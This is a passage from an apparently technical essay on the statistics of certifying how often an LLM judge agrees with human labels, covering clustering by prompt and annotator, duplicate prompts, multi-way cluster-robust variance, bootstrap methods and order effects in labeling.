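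The Reddit comparisons, usually called TL;DR, are spread much more thinly across posts, but the exact figures are less certain. Stiennon and colleagues reported 64,832 comparisons. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the work in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* and trained on 92,858 comparisons from the released training split alone. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) lists 21,111 posts next to the figure of 64,832. If those two numbers describe the same data, there are about three comparisons per post. A smaller validation subset has 7,713 summaries of 1,038 posts, or more than seven per post. Every released row includes the full text of the post, so anyone who needs a firm count can make one.

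The table below applies the running example's correlation of 0.3 to these sets. Both that value and the equal number of labels per record are assumptions.

| Data | Source records | Labels | Labels per record | Equivalent independent labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 prompts | 500 | 5 | 227 |
| SummEval, all summaries | 100 articles | 1,600 | 16 | 291 |
| SummEval, seven systems | 100 articles | 700 | 7 | 250 |
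| SummEval-OP | 32 products | 416 | 13 | 90 |
| MT-Bench votes | 80 questions | about 3,000 | about 38 | about 250 |
| TL;DR comparisons | 21,111 posts (second-hand count) | 64,832 | about 3 | about 40,000 |

Under these assumptions, all 1,600 SummEval summaries would support a certificate only slightly better than the one supported by the running example's 500 labels. The MT-Bench figure is probably too optimistic, because several votes can be about the same pair of answers, and those votes should be more alike than 0.3 implies.

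### Measured correlations

What a team needs is the correlation between judge-human disagreements on the same prompt. Existing measurements concern related quantities, and they vary a lot.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of a model's score into a part due to differences in question difficulty and a part due to the model answering the same question differently each time. The first part divided by the total is the intraclass correlation of two answers to one question. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang's typical figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for a single model's score. They imply only about 0.06 to 0.25 for the difference between two models on the same problem, because a problem that is hard for one model tends to be hard for the other, so much of the difficulty cancels.

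Judge-human disagreement is a third quantity, so neither of Wang's ranges applies to it. Some difficulty may cancel there too, since a judge and a person can both find the same answer obviously bad, but an ambiguous prompt will increase their disagreement every time.

Results on different prompts can also be correlated. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues, 2024) found that models' performance is correlated across a benchmark's prompts, and that accounting for this can change how models rank. Performance was correlated partly because the prompts were similar in meaning and partly because they exposed common weaknesses.

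None of these works measured the correlation of judge-human disagreements within a prompt, so the 0.3 in the running example remains an assumption. A team can get a first estimate from its own labels by counting the same-prompt pairs in which the judge disagrees with people on both labels. With 100 prompts and five outputs each, 1,000 pairs of labels share a prompt. At an 8% disagreement rate, the team would expect about 6 of those pairs to have two disagreements if disagreements were independent, and about 28 if their correlation were 0.3.

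### A case where clustering made little difference

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, directly tested the effect of a shared source, though on a different outcome, namely whether a judge gives the same verdict when its instructions are reworded. For 25 judges and 880 items, they measured how often the verdict stayed the same under two wordings and subtracted how often it stayed the same when they repeated an identical prompt. A negative difference means that rewording reduces agreement.

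The items came from existing datasets, and many shared an article, question or topic. The main analysis treated the items as independent. As a check, Bellibatlu and colleagues drew source records at random with replacement, kept all the items from each record, and recalculated the average. They repeated this 2,000 times.

| Task | Items | Source records | Average change in agreement | 95% interval by source record |
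|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of summaries | 250 | 92 SummEval articles | −0.179 | −0.191 to −0.167 |
| Checking facts | 250 | 125 TruthfulQA questions | −0.058 | −0.067 to −0.049 |
| Choosing the better answer | 130 | 68 MT-Bench questions | −0.052 | −0.066 to −0.040 |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 250 | 50 search topics | −0.038 | −0.046 to −0.030 |

All four intervals still exclude zero, so the conclusions hold, and none is more than 0.002 wider than the corresponding interval computed as if items were independent. For the relevance task, which has five items per topic, this small increase in width implies a design effect of at most about 1.3 and a correlation within a topic below about 0.08.

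This is good evidence that clustering can be harmless, and a reason to measure its effect before assuming it is harmful. But the result does not carry over to certified agreement, because the score compares a judge with itself and never uses the human labels. The subtraction also probably removes much of the effect of a difficult article, and the clusters are small, averaging two to five items.

Dependence among judges from the same vendor did change the results. The 25 judges came from only eight vendors, and models from one vendor tend to behave alike. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the judges by vendor, two of the four tasks no longer showed an effect clearly larger than 0.02, the smallest effect they considered meaningful.

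Their first record-level check was wrong because the script inferred the source records from the items' names and found no shared records in the fact-checking and preference tasks. It therefore reported 250 and 130 separate records, and the "record-level" intervals for those tasks simply repeated the item-level ones. The dataset already had a field with the correct source. A team looking for clusters should use the recorded origin of each row where one exists, since an identifier that differs on every row can hide a shared prompt.

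### Counting prompts in the numerator and responses in the denominator

Published results often leave out the information needed to estimate clustering. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from leading AI developers and found exact numerators and denominators for only one yes-or-no harm measure. None of the nine described the dependence between responses.

The exception was the Claude 2 model card discussed earlier, which reported four flagged prompts out of 328, with five responses sampled per prompt. Treating each prompt as one observation, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that produce at least one flagged response.

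The card does not report the rate per response, but readers can bound it. Each of the four flagged prompts had between one and five harmful responses, so between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.22%. Someone who divided 4 by 1,640 would report the lowest possible rate as the measured one.

According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected. If the other three prompts were similar and no other prompt ever produced a harmful response, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.5. This figure is a guess from one prompt, but it suggests that rare failures can be strongly clustered by prompt.

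### Duplicates, paraphrases and templates

So far, the team has known which outputs share a prompt. But a prompt can also repeat under different row numbers, which hides some of the clustering. Suppose the 100 prompts in the running example are really 50 prompts that each appear twice. Each cluster then has ten labels instead of five, which raises the design effect from 2.2 to 3.7. The 500 labels are then equivalent to 135 independent ones, down from 227.

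If both the prompt and the output repeat, the second copy may add almost no information. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran nearly all their judges at temperature zero, the setting that minimizes randomness. In 33 of 98 judge-task combinations, the judge gave the same verdict on an identical prompt at least 99% of the time. The copies can still have different human labels. Bellibatlu and colleagues removed some SummEval summaries that had identical text but conflicting expert ratings. When only two labels are possible and the copies' labels conflict, a judge that gives both copies the same verdict must disagree with exactly one of the labels.

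Paraphrases fall somewhere between copies and separate prompts. On the coherence task, the typical judge gave exactly the same rating on a five-point scale under two wordings of its instructions 76% of the time. Verdicts that match this often are clearly not independent. However, the text under evaluation stayed the same and only the judge's instructions changed, so the figure is a rough guide to what happens when two users phrase the same request differently.

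Prompts made from the same template are also related, but more loosely. A team might write "Explain [topic] to a ten-year-old" and fill in 25 topics. The judge's accuracy may vary by topic, but if it rates technical answers higher than people do, it will make that mistake on all 25 prompts. Kaur notes that safety benchmark prompts typically come from a modest number of such templates. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1 within each template, the design effect is 3.4.

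As with the MMLU-Pro subjects, a team can skip this correction if the deployed system will use the same templates in the same proportions, but not if users will write their own requests.

### Popular prompts in real traffic

The cases above might suggest a simple rule, which is to delete the duplicates. For data from real users, this can be a mistake.

Suppose a company draws 500 requests at random from its logs, with one output each, and the judge accepts all 500 outputs. A hundred of the requests are the same, "Tell me a joke", because that request makes up a fifth of the traffic. The 500 labels are independent despite the repeats, because every draw has a 20% chance of being the joke request, whatever the other draws are. Each label also has the same chance of being a disagreement, which is the selective risk over the company's traffic, so the binomial bound is valid.

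Labels drawn at random can share a prompt and still be independent. If we know that two draws are both joke requests, a disagreement on one makes a disagreement on the other more likely. If we know that they are different requests, the correlation is slightly negative on average. Over random draws, these two effects cancel exactly. In the running example, the team decided in advance to collect five outputs for every prompt, so labels 1 and 2 always share a prompt and no negative correlation offsets the positive one.

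Deleting the repeated jokes would mean estimating the disagreement rate for a population in which people hardly ever ask for jokes. Suppose the judge never disagrees with people about jokes, and its 40 disagreements are all among the other 400 requests. On the full sample, the disagreement rate is 8%, the upper bound is 9.8%, and the judge passes. With 99 of the jokes deleted, the rate is 40 in 401, the upper bound rises to about 12%, and the judge fails.

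Deleting the copies can also make the disagreement rate look too low, which is worse. If 30 of the 40 disagreements are about jokes, only 10 or 11 remain among the 401 labels left. The bound falls to about 4%, so the company would certify 96% agreement for a judge that disagrees with people on roughly 8% of the requests it receives.

Keeping all the rows and treating the jokes as one cluster avoids this bias but exaggerates the uncertainty. In the first version of the example, where the judge never errs on jokes, a standard cluster calculation gives a standard error of 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.2. This raises the approximate upper bound to 10.6%, so a judge with a valid certificate fails. The calculation treats the popularity of jokes as chance, as if some other request could have been the popular one, but the company drew its sample from traffic in which jokes really are a fifth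 of requests.

Deleting repeated prompts is right when the certificate is meant to cover distinct requests. For example, a team might want to know how well its judge handles the range of things people ask, with each request counted once. The resulting agreement rate is not the one an average user will experience, so the certificate should state which of the two it covers.

### Duplicates that come from building the dataset

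The argument for keeping duplicates applies only if random sampling produced them, and often it did not. A team may merge two datasets that both contain MT-Bench questions, copy examples from a rare category to balance the data, or store the two orders of a comparison as separate rows. JudgeSense, for example, has 130 preference items but 260 rows, because each pair appears in both orders. In these cases, whoever built the dataset determined the number of copies. Extra copies do not make the result more precise, and they give too much weight to prompts that have more copies than others.

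The team has to know how the rows were collected to tell which case applies. Two files could contain the same 500 rows, one from random draws and the other from copying, and only the first would justify the binomial bound.

If the records are poor, comparing the calibration set with the log can help show whether shared prompts come from traffic or from how the set was built. The probability that two random requests have the same prompt is the sum of the squares of every prompt's share of traffic. If one prompt makes up 20% of traffic and all others are rare, that is about 4%. In the running example, 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs of labels share a prompt, or 0.8%. If random pairs from the team's log matched only 0.01% of the time, we would expect about 12 matching pairs, so nearly all of the 1,000 must come from how the set was built.

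Sessions are harder to classify. A dissatisfied user may send nearly the same request five times in a row. Kaur argues that in red-teaming, where experts try to provoke harmful behavior, a hundred attempts by one expert count as a single trial if each is based on the result of the last. A team that samples whole sessions should likewise treat each session as a cluster. If it instead samples single requests at random from a very large log, it will rarely pick two from the same session, so the labels are close to independent draws from that log. Even then, the certificate covers only that log, and a different request may be popular next month.

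Removing duplicates also involves choices that affect the result. In the MT-Bench data, Bellibatlu and colleagues found comparisons that reused the same answer text but had contradictory human verdicts. They could resolve the conflicts by dropping some comparisons, but the result depended on which ones they kept first. Keeping the clearest human majorities first left 106 items, of which 90.6% had unanimous votes. Keeping the most contested first left 130 items, of which 75.4% were unanimous. They chose the second set because one on which people nearly always agree cannot separate a good judge from a mediocre one. A judge would presumably agree with the human labels more often on the first set, although both sets came from the same votes.

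### Finding near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find once the team standardizes capitalization, spacing and punctuation. A program can find lightly edited prompts by counting the short word sequences that two prompts share. Paraphrases may share few words, so finding them usually takes an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The team then picks a similarity cutoff, links every pair of prompts above it, and treats each connected group as a cluster.

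Kaur used word-based and embedding-based similarity to compare two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts' average similarity to each other was 0.18 by words and 0.19 by embeddings, while their average similarity to the real requests was only about 0.06 by either measure. Such averages show that a benchmark covers a narrow range, but they do not identify duplicates, because a set with a few dozen exact copies among thousands of unrelated prompts would still have a low average.

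Choosing the cutoff is difficult because similar text does not always mean a similar task. "What is the capital of Austria?" and "What is the capital of Australia?" differ by only a few letters, but a judge could easily grade answers to one correctly and answers to the other incorrectly. Links can also form chains. If A resembles B and B resembles C, all three end up in one cluster even if A and C have little in common. With a loose cutoff, most of the dataset can merge into a single cluster this way.

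The harm from a wrong cutoff depends on how the team uses the clusters. Suppose the 100 prompts in the running example are 50 pairs of paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.3 between labels for the same prompt and 0.1 between labels for the two paraphrases. The correct design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.1 = 2.7. A strict cutoff that misses the paraphrases gives 2.2, which understates the uncertainty. A looser cutoff that catches them gives 2.7 only if the team re-estimates the correlation for the larger clusters, where it averages about 0.19. Reusing 0.3 would give 3.7, which is too high.

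If the cutoff is so loose that it pairs unrelated prompts, the extra correlations are zero and the design effect stays at 2.2 on average. The main drawback is having fewer clusters to estimate it from, so a loose cutoff is usually safer for grouping as long as many clusters remain. A strict cutoff is usually safer when deleting prompts, because a loose one removes prompts that were actually different. It is sensible to repeat the calculation at several cutoffs and check whether the certificate still passes.

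No text-based cutoff will find every link, because the common weaknesses that Siska and colleagues identified can connect prompts that look nothing alike. For example, a judge that is bad at date arithmetic may fail on questions about a lease, a pregnancy and the French Revolution, which a similarity search would put in three different clusters.

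## Labels that share an annotator

An annotator effect is a tendency that shifts all of one person's labels. Some annotators are stricter than others, some prefer long answers, and some interpret the guidelines differently. If the judge favors short answers, it will keep disagreeing with an annotator who prefers long ones, even on unrelated prompts, so grouping the labels by prompt does not account for this dependence.

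Random mistakes usually raise the judge's disagreement rate, but they don't make the labels dependent. An annotator who clicks the wrong button may create a disagreement on that label, but the slip doesn't help to predict any other label.

Annotators can also disagree about an item without any annotator effect. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each conversation turn, and all five agreed on only about 25% of the turns. If different people dissent each time, the turns are probably ambiguous, but if the same person always dissents, that person has an annotator effect. The share of unanimous items can be identical in both cases, so a team needs to know who gave each label to tell them apart.

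### Which annotators the certificate covers

Suppose a company has five reviewers who check chatbot answers, and it wants a judge to take over part of their work. It needs to know how often the judge will disagree with these five people. Each reviewer labels 100 of the 500 outputs in the running example, and the judge disagrees with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 of their labels respectively, or 40 in total.

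The differences between the five reviewers do not make 8% a less precise estimate of their average. Their tastes are a fixed part of that average, as the popularity of the joke request was in the earlier example. The variance is slightly below the binomial variance because every repetition of the exercise would include exactly 100 labels from each reviewer. The company therefore needs no correction for annotators, although it still needs one for shared prompts. The certificate stops applying if the mix of reviewers changes. If the fifth reviewer takes over all the checking, the relevant rate is that person's own, which was 12% in the sample.

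Other teams want a certificate that covers annotators who have not labeled anything yet, such as new reviewers from the same agency. The five existing annotators are then a small sample from a larger pool, no matter how many labels each one provides.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with individual annotators on four content moderation datasets. The models consistently diverged more from some demographic groups than from others. If a judge is certified on a pool with few members of a group from which it diverges more, it may agree with that group much less often than its certified rate.

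### The variance when labels share prompts and annotators

Let m_P be the number of labels per prompt and m_A the number per annotator. Let ρ_P be the correlation between disagreements that comes from sharing a prompt, and ρ_A the correlation that comes from sharing an annotator. If the two effects simply add up, the variance of the observed disagreement rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{R(1-R)}{n}\,[1 + (m_P-1)\rho_P + (m_A-1)\rho_A]$$

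Each label shares its prompt with m_P − 1 other labels and its annotator with m_A − 1 others. The formula counts a label with the same prompt and annotator in both terms. It is a version of a formula in *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) for data arranged in rows and columns, such as customers and films. When annotators label different numbers of items, m_A needs the same correction as unequal prompt clusters. For example, if one annotator labels 300 items and four others label 50 each, m_A is 200 instead of the average of 100. The formula leaves out an annotator's unusual reading of a particular prompt, which adds further correlation if the same person labels several outputs for that prompt.

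At an average disagreement rate of 10%, even a ρ_A of 0.02 means that the judge's disagreement rate varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 4.2 percentage points, so rates of 6% and 14% would both be ordinary. With 100 labels per annotator, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02, or 2.98, before accounting for shared prompts. The 500 labels are then equivalent to 168 independent ones, and the approximate upper bound on the disagreement rate rises from 9.8% to 11.4%.

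Adding the prompt correlation of 0.3 raises the design effect to 4.18 and the bound to about 12.2%. Under the normal approximation used earlier, a bound that ignores both kinds of clustering would fail about 27% of the time instead of 10%.

The table shows how the number of annotators changes the result, with 500 labels and a ρ_A of 0.02 throughout.

| Annotators | Labels each | Design effect, annotators only | Effective labels, annotators only | Effective labels, prompts included |
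|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 10.98 | 46 | 41 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.98 | 168 | 120 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.98 | 253 | 157 |
| 50 | 10 | 1.18 | 424 | 210 |
| 500 | 1 | 1.00 | 500 | 227 |

As with extra outputs for the same prompts, more labels from the same people help only up to a limit. For five annotators, the limit is 5/0.02, or 250 effective labels, which is too few at an 8% disagreement rate to produce a certificate that covers new annotators at the 10% target. Even without clustering by prompt, the team would need about 40 annotators to pass with 500 labels.

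### One annotator who labels everything

When one person labels the whole set, every pair of labels shares an annotator. The team can't detect this dependence in the data or estimate how much annotators differ, because it has no second annotator for comparison. Apart from the shared prompts, the labels are independent as a record of that person's opinions, so the binomial certificate is valid for agreement with that one person.

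The certificate can be badly wrong for a wider pool of annotators. If the average disagreement rate over the pool is exactly 10% and ρ_A is 0.02, about a third of teams would happen to hire an annotator who produces 40 or fewer disagreements, whereas the certificate allows this for only a tenth of teams.

Some recent validations rely mostly on one annotator. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, one expert labeled all 320 responses used to validate the judge. A second expert labeled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels. For a four-way label of what happened to the model's original claim, Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.52 between the judge and the human labels and 0.54 between the two experts. The paper reasonably takes these similar values as a sign that the distinction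 is hard for everyone. But because the experts disagreed with each other about as much as the judge disagreed with the human labels, a different main annotator might have given a different result.

Close agreement between annotators is more reassuring when they are independent. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026), the two annotators were the paper's authors. They scored the same 102 pairs of items under three sets of instructions and reached a κ of 0.902. Two people who worked on the same study probably interpret the task in the same way, and a newcomer may not share that interpretation.

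### When the same people vote on every item

Majority voting is good at removing random mistakes. If three annotators each get a two-way label wrong 10% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Voting also deals with annotator effects if every item gets a new draw of three people from a large pool, because two items then rarely share an annotator.

If the same three people vote on every item, the panel is in effect a single annotator. When two of them prefer long answers, the majority will tend to prefer long answers on all 500 items, and the third person's taste will hardly affect the labels. The votes are a sound basis for a certificate about agreement with this panel's majority, but they contain much less information about the majority of another panel.

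A rough calculation shows how much less. Averaging three people's tendencies cuts the variance to a third, which would lower the correlation from 0.02 to about 0.007. But all 500 labels now share it, so the design effect is about 4.3. That is worse than the 2.98 from splitting the items among five people with no voting at all, and it takes 1,500 individual labels instead of 500. (A majority is not an average, and disagreeing with a majority is not the same event as disagreeing with one person, so the comparison is only indicative.)

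Small expert studies often use a fixed panel. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three senior law students, supervised by one expert, rate the same set of a model's analyses of 22 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The AI judges were consistent but matched the students' ratings only weakly. Having all three students rate every analysis was the right way to measure how far they agreed with each other. However, adding cases or taking a vote among the three would not show how well the AI judges match other lawyers.

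Voting does not remove a habit that most of the pool shares, even when the voters change. Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, asked astronomers to sort 1,256 images of radio galaxies into two main classes, FRI and FRII, and a hybrid class. Eight people responded, giving each image an average of 3.7 labels, or 4.7 including the dataset's original labels. Several reported choosing FRII by default when the image was too coarse to tell, so votes on faint galaxies were often unanimous even though the voters were unsure.

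The method draws its calibration labels at random from the annotators' votes, so an ambiguous image gets a mixture of labels. Unanimous default votes remove the mixture and give ambiguous images scores that are too low, which lowers the conformal cutoff and makes the prediction sets too small. Walls and colleagues write that annotator behavior "may have caused under-coverage", meaning the sets contain the true class less often than guaranteed. They could not check, because nobody knows the true classes. They suggest asking annotators how confident they are and weighting the votes accordingly. They also recommend more annotations per image, but this would help only if the new annotators did not have the same habit.

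### How much annotators differ

The size of annotator effects varies greatly between tasks. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) reanalyzed their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarized the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's output for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, producing 6,960 ratings. Because all three rated every output, the analysis could separate the annotators' effects from those of the sentences.

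The three annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Differences between annotators accounted for 29.1% of the random variation in ratings, differences between sentences for 7.3%, and annotators' differing reactions to particular sentences for 22.9%. Each extra emoji was associated with 0.33 more points from one annotator and 0.09 from another, while the third showed no clear preference about length.

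The usual analysis averages the three ratings and treats the sentences as the only random sample. By that analysis, 19 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly. When Sadab and Sakhawat also treated the annotators as a sample from a larger pool, none did. Leaving out one annotator changed the winning model in two of three cases, and one model ranked first with one pair of annotators and last with another. They calculated that a reliable ranking would need 27 annotators at the current number of sentences, and that no number of sentences would be enough with three annotators.

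These results come from emoji ratings and don't translate directly into a correlation of judge-human disagreements. Differences in strictness largely cancel when annotators compare two answers, because an annotator who gives every answer a low score can still pick the same winner as everyone else. But an annotator's preference for longer answers can still affect which one they pick.

At the other extreme, the nine annotators in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) agreed almost perfectly in their ratings of 300 responses. The average correlation between two annotators was 0.967. Their average rating had a reliability of 0.996 on a measure that counts differences in strictness as error, which implies about 0.965 for one annotator's ratings. Correcting for annotator effects there would change very little.

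Validations of AI judges mostly fall in between, and they are usually too small to measure the effect. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of harmful social behavior in chatbots, had six annotators check 30 of the judge's verdicts each. The judge's agreement with individual annotators ranged from 76.7% to 93.3%. The six rates have a standard deviation of 6.0 points, close to the 6.2 points that chance alone would produce with 30 labels each. A ρ_A of 0.02 would raise the expected standard deviation only to about 7.8 points, and six annotators are too few to distinguish that from 6.2.

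The annotators worked in pairs, and the first pair disagreed on four of their 30 shared items. The reported agreement rates imply that the judge agreed with the first annotator on all four. This might be because the two annotators read the rules differently, but with only four items, a result this one-sided has a one in eight chance of occurring by luck.

Other studies report a similar spread. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the κ between the judge and each of five experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.88. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared several judges with two annotators. Agreement was lower with the first annotator, at 80.4% to 90.2%, and one judge flagged 12 claims that this annotator accepted. The paper attributes this to the judge's stricter reading of borderline cases. But the annotators labeled different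 claims, so differences between the claims could also explain the gap. Assigning items to annotators at random, with some overlap, makes the two explanations easier to separate.

### Estimating the variance from the data

A team that knows who labeled what can estimate the variance without assuming values for the two correlations. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*, developed a method for regression models that also works for a simple rate. The team scores each label 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement, subtracts the overall rate, and adds up the results within each cluster. It then squares these sums, adds the squares together and divides by n². Doing this with prompts as the clusters gives V_P, and doing it with annotators gives V_A. A third calculation, V_PA, uses every combination of one prompt and one annotator as a cluster. The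 two-way variance is

$$\hat V = \hat V_P + \hat V_A - \hat V_{PA}$$

The subtraction is needed because V_P and V_A each count the pairs of labels that share both a prompt and an annotator, including each label paired with itself. If each annotator has a separate set of prompts, the prompts are nested within annotators, and the team can cluster by annotator alone.

Suppose the five reviewers from the earlier example, with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 disagreements, each labeled one output for every prompt. Their totals differ from the average of 8 by −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, and the squares of these differences add up to 40. Dividing by 500², applying the usual correction for a small number of clusters (5/4) and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.41 percentage points when clustering by reviewer. Clustering by prompt gives 1.80 points if ρ_P is 0.3, and the binomial standard error, which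 applies to V_PA here, is 1.21 points. Adding the first two variances, subtracting the third and taking the square root gives a two-way standard error of 1.94 points.

The team needs a multiplier to turn this into a bound. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, describe the convention of using a t distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the smaller of the two cluster counts. With five annotators, the multiplier for a 90% upper bound is 1.53 instead of 1.28, and the bound on the disagreement rate is 11.0%. With two annotators, the multiplier would be 3.08. With one, there are no degrees of freedom, so the method gives no bound.

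The larger multiplier only partly solves the problem, because the method of Cameron and colleagues assumes many clusters in both dimensions. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that confidence intervals with too few clusters contain the true value less often than they should. With only five reviewers, for example, ρ_A is hard to estimate. Their rates imply a ρ_A of only about 0.004, but if the true value were 0.02, five annotators would produce rates at least this close together about 23% of the time. A standard test for differences between the five would fail to detect a correlation of 0.02 about half the time.

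Because of the subtraction, the estimated variance can be negative when there are very few clusters. Cameron and colleagues suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors in that case. MacKinnon and colleagues always use the largest of the two-way and one-way standard errors, and they recommend computing each part with a jackknife, which leaves out one cluster at a time and measures how much the estimate moves. In their simulations this combination was often surprisingly accurate. Here, leaving out one reviewer at a time gives disagreement rates between 7.0% and 9.0%. Whichever formula is used, though, five reviewers provide little information about the pool they came from.

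### Resampling prompts and annotators

Another approach is the bootstrap, the repeated resampling that Bellibatlu and colleagues used on source records. Drawing individual labels would break up the clusters, so Owen draws prompts and annotators separately, each with replacement, and keeps the labels that the drawn annotators gave to the drawn prompts. If a prompt is drawn twice and an annotator three times, the label that annotator gave that prompt appears six times in the new dataset. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) applies the same rule to people who respond to a list of words. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to more than two factors, so a team could resample chatbots as well.

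Owen cites a proof by Peter McCullagh that no bootstrap gives exactly the right variance for data of this kind. Owen's version usually overestimates the variance slightly on large datasets, because it counts the independent noise in single labels about three times. This hardly matters in a set of 100 million Netflix ratings, where resampling single ratings would understate the variance due to films by a factor of about 56,000.

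Five annotators are too few for the method to work well. In the running example, Owen's exact formula implies that the bootstrap recovers on average only 80% of the variance due to annotators. The bootstrap also counts the noise 2.6 times. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.02, the second error outweighs the first, so the total variance estimate is about 16% too high. With many more prompts and the same five people, the noise would become negligible and the estimate would fall towards 80% of the true variance.

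For two-way data, *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) instead passes on the advice to use a wild bootstrap on the dimension with the fewest clusters. This method keeps all the labels and randomly flips the sign of each cluster's deviations from the model. With five annotators there are only 32 ways to flip the signs, so the result is coarse.

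## Labels gathered in time order, and block corrections

Labels collected close together in time can be dependent even when they come from different prompts and different annotators. Annotators learn the task during their first batches and tire towards the end of a long session. A team may rewrite its guidelines partway through because annotators keep asking about the same edge case. If the items come from live traffic, a school deadline can fill an afternoon with essay requests, and a judge that scores essays too high will differ from the human labels on many of them in a row.

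### Stable runs and trends

A sequence of labels is stationary if any run of consecutive labels has the same joint distribution whenever the run begins. Neighboring labels can still be alike. The team may have strict days and lenient days, as long as neither kind becomes more common over time. The harm then comes from extra variance, as it does with shared prompts. If r_h is the correlation between disagreements on two labels h places apart, the design effect for a long sequence is

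$$1 + 2\,(r_1 + r_2 + r_3 + \dots)$$

The 2 is there because each label has neighbors on both sides.

Ignoring shared prompts, suppose the correlation is 0.3 between neighboring labels, 0.09 between labels two places apart, 0.027 between labels three places apart, and so on. The design effect is then 1.86, so the 500 labels in the running example provide as much information as 269 independent ones, and the upper bound on the disagreement rate rises from 9.8% to about 10.6%. If the correlation shrinks geometrically with distance like this, a correlation of about 0.11 between neighbors is enough to make the certificate fail.

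A weaker correlation can raise the design effect more if it lasts longer. If neighboring labels have a correlation of 0.05 that shrinks by only 5% with each further place in the order, the design effect is about 2.9 and the bound is about 11.4%.

A trend over time is a different problem. Suppose the judge disagrees with people on 12 of the first 100 labels, then on 10, 8, 6 and 4 of the next four hundreds. The total is still 40 of 500, or 8%. Independent labels would rarely show a trend this strong (a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.02), so the disagreement rate probably wasn't 8% at either the start or the end of labeling. If the annotators were learning, and the last hundred labels reflect the standard the team wants, the certificate is too pessimistic. If the numbers came in the opposite order because users' requests were getting harder, the rate after deployment could be 12%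 or more.

That last case is distribution shift. Correcting for dependence can't make the certificate valid, so the team needs newer labels. With a few weeks of data, the team often can't tell a trend from a slow swing that will reverse, so it has to rely on what it knows about the causes of the change.

### How large order effects are

*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) tested whether a worker's label for one item helped predict their next one, after controlling for the next item's quality. When reliable workers scored machine translations, the coefficient was 0.030, so an unusually high score slightly raised the next one. Among workers whose ratings failed quality checks, it was 0.192. For the reliable workers, the effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-item task to 0.015 in the last third, probably because they were getting used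 to the scale.

In two tasks with only two possible answers, the effect was reversed, possibly because people expect answers to alternate. After giving one answer, a good worker's odds of giving it again were about 16% lower in one task and 43% lower in the other. Ratings of the emotions in news headlines showed no clear effect among the better workers.

Averaging several workers does not remove these effects if everyone sees the items in the same order. With a single worker, a translation scored 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. With the average of 15 workers, the gap was still 0.12.

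Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024), in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, found that labeling changed gradually within batches. They analyzed labels from 908 people, each of whom had a batch of 50 tweets in random order. The 50th tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled "hate speech", and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled "offensive language". Fatigue or boredom might explain this. But all 15 people who labeled a given batch saw it in the same order, and Beck and colleagues could not rule out a fault in the randomization. The change starts again with every batch, so it would not add up to a trend over a whole project.

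Changes to the labeling form can have larger effects. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first, and 39.3% when the offensive language question came first. A team that reordered its form halfway through labeling could see a jump of this size in its calibration set.

These figures concern the labels, and disagreements with a judge may behave differently. If neighboring disagreements had a correlation of 0.03, the design effect would be only 1.06, which is too small to overturn even the narrow certificate in the running example. Slower influences are more worrying. If changing conditions moved the true disagreement rate from week to week with a standard deviation of 3 points around 10%, five weeks of 100 labels each would have a design effect of about 2. Annotation research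 often leaves out such changes, so it is hard to tell how common they are. For example, *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why people label offensive language differently, does not account for batch effects or the order of items.

### Why shuffling the calibration set does nothing

Shuffling the labels before computing the threshold would not help, because the Clopper–Pearson bound, split conformal prediction and SCOPE all give the same threshold whatever order the labels are in.

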